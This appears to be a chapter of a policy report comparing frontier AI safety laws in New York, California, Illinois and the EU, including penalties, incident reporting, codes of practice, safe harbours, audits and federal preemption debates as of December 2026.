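Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained that the draft imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it closely with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

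The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is stricter than California's in a few places. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add reporting rules, and the large developers pay its costs. Large developers must file a disclosure statement naming their main owners and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement is closer to registration than licensing, because the text gives the office no grounds for refusing a company whose model seems dangerous. New York kept California's definition of an incident, including the gap in it.

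Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that takes effect in January 2027 and adds yearly outside audits from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, since developers operate the same models in every state. Dougherty (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market.

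Industry influenced how mild these laws are. Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to a bill analysis for the California Assembly. Legislators cut the bill's top penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by technology companies. A million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. In the earlier example of Marlowe and Larkfield, skipping a test while the rival ran one was worth $2 billion, so a fine of this size would not change that choice by itself, though bad publicity from a lawsuit might have more effect.

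### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, although a developer can try to rebut this. Developers must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, then assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

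Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's top penalty for a single violation. The Commission can also demand access to a model and order a company to withdraw it from the European market, which no official in California or New York can do under the state laws. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. No fine against a frontier developer appears to be public, and four months is too short to tell whether the Commission is lenient or slow.

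| | The Accord | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Six companies that signed | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10^25 operations |
| Safety plan | Promised controls, with no duty to publish | Required and public | Required and public, "in detail" | Developers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce the risks |
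| Who decides the content | The company | The company, on ten set subjects | As in California | The Act sets aims, and a code suggests how to meet them |
| Who checks | The company's own team, an auditor it chooses and its board | The attorney general | A new state office and the attorney general | The Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | "Without undue delay" |
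| Top penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 29 September 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

### A required plan that the company writes itself

People who disagree about regulation in general support California's approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but gives public bodies the means to verify their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus is emerging on published safety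 frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws.

This design deals well with two of the arguments for opt-in standards. The law names no benchmark, so it doesn't lock in immature tests, and a company can update its framework in a week. The law also covers developers that never join a voluntary standard. Microsoft and Amazon could decline to sign the Accord, but SB 53 applies to either company if it trains a model above the threshold. Brookings pointed out that much of the law turns what large companies already claim to do into a common duty, which makes competition fairer between them and rivals that do less.

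California's law does much less about weak plans. A framework could cover all ten required subjects and still be as poor as most of those that Stelling and colleagues scored. The law may even discourage improvement, because a company can face a penalty for missing a particular test it promised to run before each release, but hardly for breaking a promise of "appropriate testing". It also doesn't prevent a race to lower standards, since any developer may lower its own as long as it says so. Each company also still decides how much danger is acceptable for people who aren't its customers.

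The law can also miss a dangerous model, as can any law that relies on a fixed computing threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

### A code of practice as one way to comply

The EU handles weak plans by attaching a much more detailed document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, to a short legal duty. Independent experts wrote the code with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

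Companies must obey the Act, but they can choose whether to sign the code. Those that sign can use the code to show that they meet their duties, while those that don't must show the Commission that their own methods are adequate, and can expect more questions. For example, a company that hasn't signed may measure biological risk with a method the code doesn't mention, but it has to persuade officials that the method works.

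Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Amazon and Microsoft accepted the European code but not the Accord, while Meta did the reverse. Meta's objections also concerned matters that the Accord doesn't cover, such as copyright, so its choice doesn't prove that it dislikes enforceable safety rules. Still, whether a company signed one is a poor guide to whether it will sign the other.

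The code is more specific about incidents than the American state laws. It gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including cyberattacks. That category fits the 2026 break-ins far better than California's definition does, though it is unclear how far the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally.

This design probably answers more objections than the others discussed here. Experts can revise a code without reopening the Act, companies remain free to do something better, and the duty still applies to those that don't sign. But the arrangement is complex, and a start-up may sign because it can't afford to defend an alternative, which makes the code less optional for small companies than for large ones. The experts also finished the code two months after the Act's deadline of May 2025.

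### Legal protection for following NIST's framework

A safe harbour starts from the other end, by rewarding companies that adopt a standard instead of obliging them to.

Cybersecurity law used this idea earlier. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business that loses customers' personal data to hackers has a defence against certain lawsuits if its security programme reasonably followed a recognised standard, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The law does not require businesses to follow a standard, but those that don't cannot use this defence.

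Texas applied the idea to AI in a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The law forbids a short list of deliberate abuses, such as building an AI system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a comparable framework. Colorado's 2024 law on AI in decisions such as hiring contained a similar defence, but legislators later postponed the law's start date. Neither law was written to address the catastrophic risks that people fear from frontier models.

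In a narrower arrangement, officials in California and New York may designate a federal law or guidance document on incident reporting as equivalent to their state's rules. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead. After that, failing to meet the federal standard violates state law. A voluntary federal guideline could therefore become binding on a company that chose it, without an act of Congress. The October 2026 practices for AI incidents from NSA, CISA and CAISI would be a natural candidate if they were as strict as the state rules on reporting.

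A safe harbour can make a company's lawyers less wary of making specific promises. A safe harbour like Texas's also rewards companies for looking for their own mistakes, which fear of penalties can discourage.

NIST's AI framework is a weak basis for a safe harbour covering large risks, because each organisation sets its own limits under it. A frontier developer could follow the framework, accept a real chance of helping someone build a biological weapon, and still claim protection. The victims would then be worse off than with no safe harbour, because they would lose part of their claim for damages. A legislature could avoid this by tying the protection to a standard that itself sets limits, but nobody has yet agreed on one. It would also need to consider who controls the standard's text. In 2025 the White House told NIST to remove several subjects from the framework, and under a safe harbour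 such an edit could change who wins a lawsuit.

### Outside auditors and supervised industry bodies

Illinois is the first state to make large frontier developers pay for an independent audit every year. From 2028, the auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law and describe each deviation (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state. The penalties match New York's.

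That fixes one of the Accord's worst omissions, because developers can no longer keep a damning report private. But the developer still chooses the auditor and, judging by the firm's account, pays for the audit. Illinois could do as Gujarat did, assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund. The state can already charge developers for the cost of administering the law, so adding such a fund would take only a modest amendment. The supply of auditors is a harder problem. An early version of SB 53 also required audits, but only from 2030, to give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow, according to another analysis for the California Assembly. The final law doesn't include the requirement.

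A state could also license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers. SB 813, a California bill, proposed in 2025 that the attorney general approve such bodies. Certification would have been optional, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits over harm caused by their models. The bill stalled that spring. Under such a scheme, the licensed bodies would compete for a few very large customers and could win them most easily by requiring less of them, so the state would have to be willing to withdraw licences.

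Securities trading avoids that competition by having one main body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it, approves most of its rules and hears appeals. People often call this self-regulation, but firms that buy and sell shares for the public generally have to join.

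An AI version of FINRA would avoid the current weakness of INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, which start-ups can choose not to join. Members' fees could pay for experts whom no government office can afford, and Congress could let the body set common limits on releases without exposing rivals to antitrust suits. Capture by its members would still be a problem, and might be worse than in finance. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk angering any one of them. A body for frontier AI might have ten members, and losing the cooperation of two would cripple it. Supervision can also fail. Bernard Madoff's firm was a member of FINRA and its predecessor for decades, and neither they nor the Securities and Exchange Commission uncovered his fraud before he confessed in 2008.

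### The federal position in December 2026

All of the American examples come from the states, and the Trump administration has been trying to stop them from making such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order setting up a Justice Department group to challenge state AI laws in court and directing officials to tie some federal broadband money to a state's approach to AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order was meant to protect innovation from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" across the states.

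An executive order can't cancel a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. KPMG (2026) warned in August that the order might lead to challenges to the three frontier laws, and said it was unclear whether the option to follow federal guidance would protect them. No court appears to have blocked any of the three.

The complaint about inconsistency is fair for AI law as a whole but weak for frontier models, because the three states have worked hard to match their laws to each other. The main remaining differences are the deadline for reporting incidents and the Illinois audit. A developer can handle the different deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours.

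AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the White House's March plan to override state AI laws as proposed, not enacted, in its entry *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On the day of the Accord, the vice president again praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the administration was considering whether to turn the Accord into law. The Accord says that legislation "may make sense" over time, but no bill to codify its four layers seems to have followed.

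Two proposals in Congress show how far apart the options are:

- The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would set up a federal framework and block state and local laws on the development of AI models for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it when Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) came out in December.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

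Preemption could strengthen or weaken safety rules, depending on what replaces the state laws. If Congress passed the draft in spring 2027 with duties as strict as California's, companies would have a single set of rules and all 50 states would benefit. If the federal duties were weaker, developers would no longer be legally required to follow their own frameworks, and the Illinois audits would probably never begin. The Sanders and Casar bill addresses the argument about racing more fully than any of the mixed designs, because no American rival could get ahead. It doesn't address the objection about China, and much would depend on how officials define a precursor to something that doesn't yet exist.

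The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, with Democrats in control of both houses after the November elections. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats are likely to be more willing than the outgoing majority to write safety duties into law, but Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

On 7 December, California legislators introduced several bills that go beyond SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorsed two of them. He thinks AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would limit the share of computing power that developers may use for AI research, set a minimum for safety spending, and make developers wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Another bill, SB 11, would impose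 an outright moratorium. Newsweek noted that the federal draft could conflict with some of these requirements, so a state law passed in 2027 might not last long.
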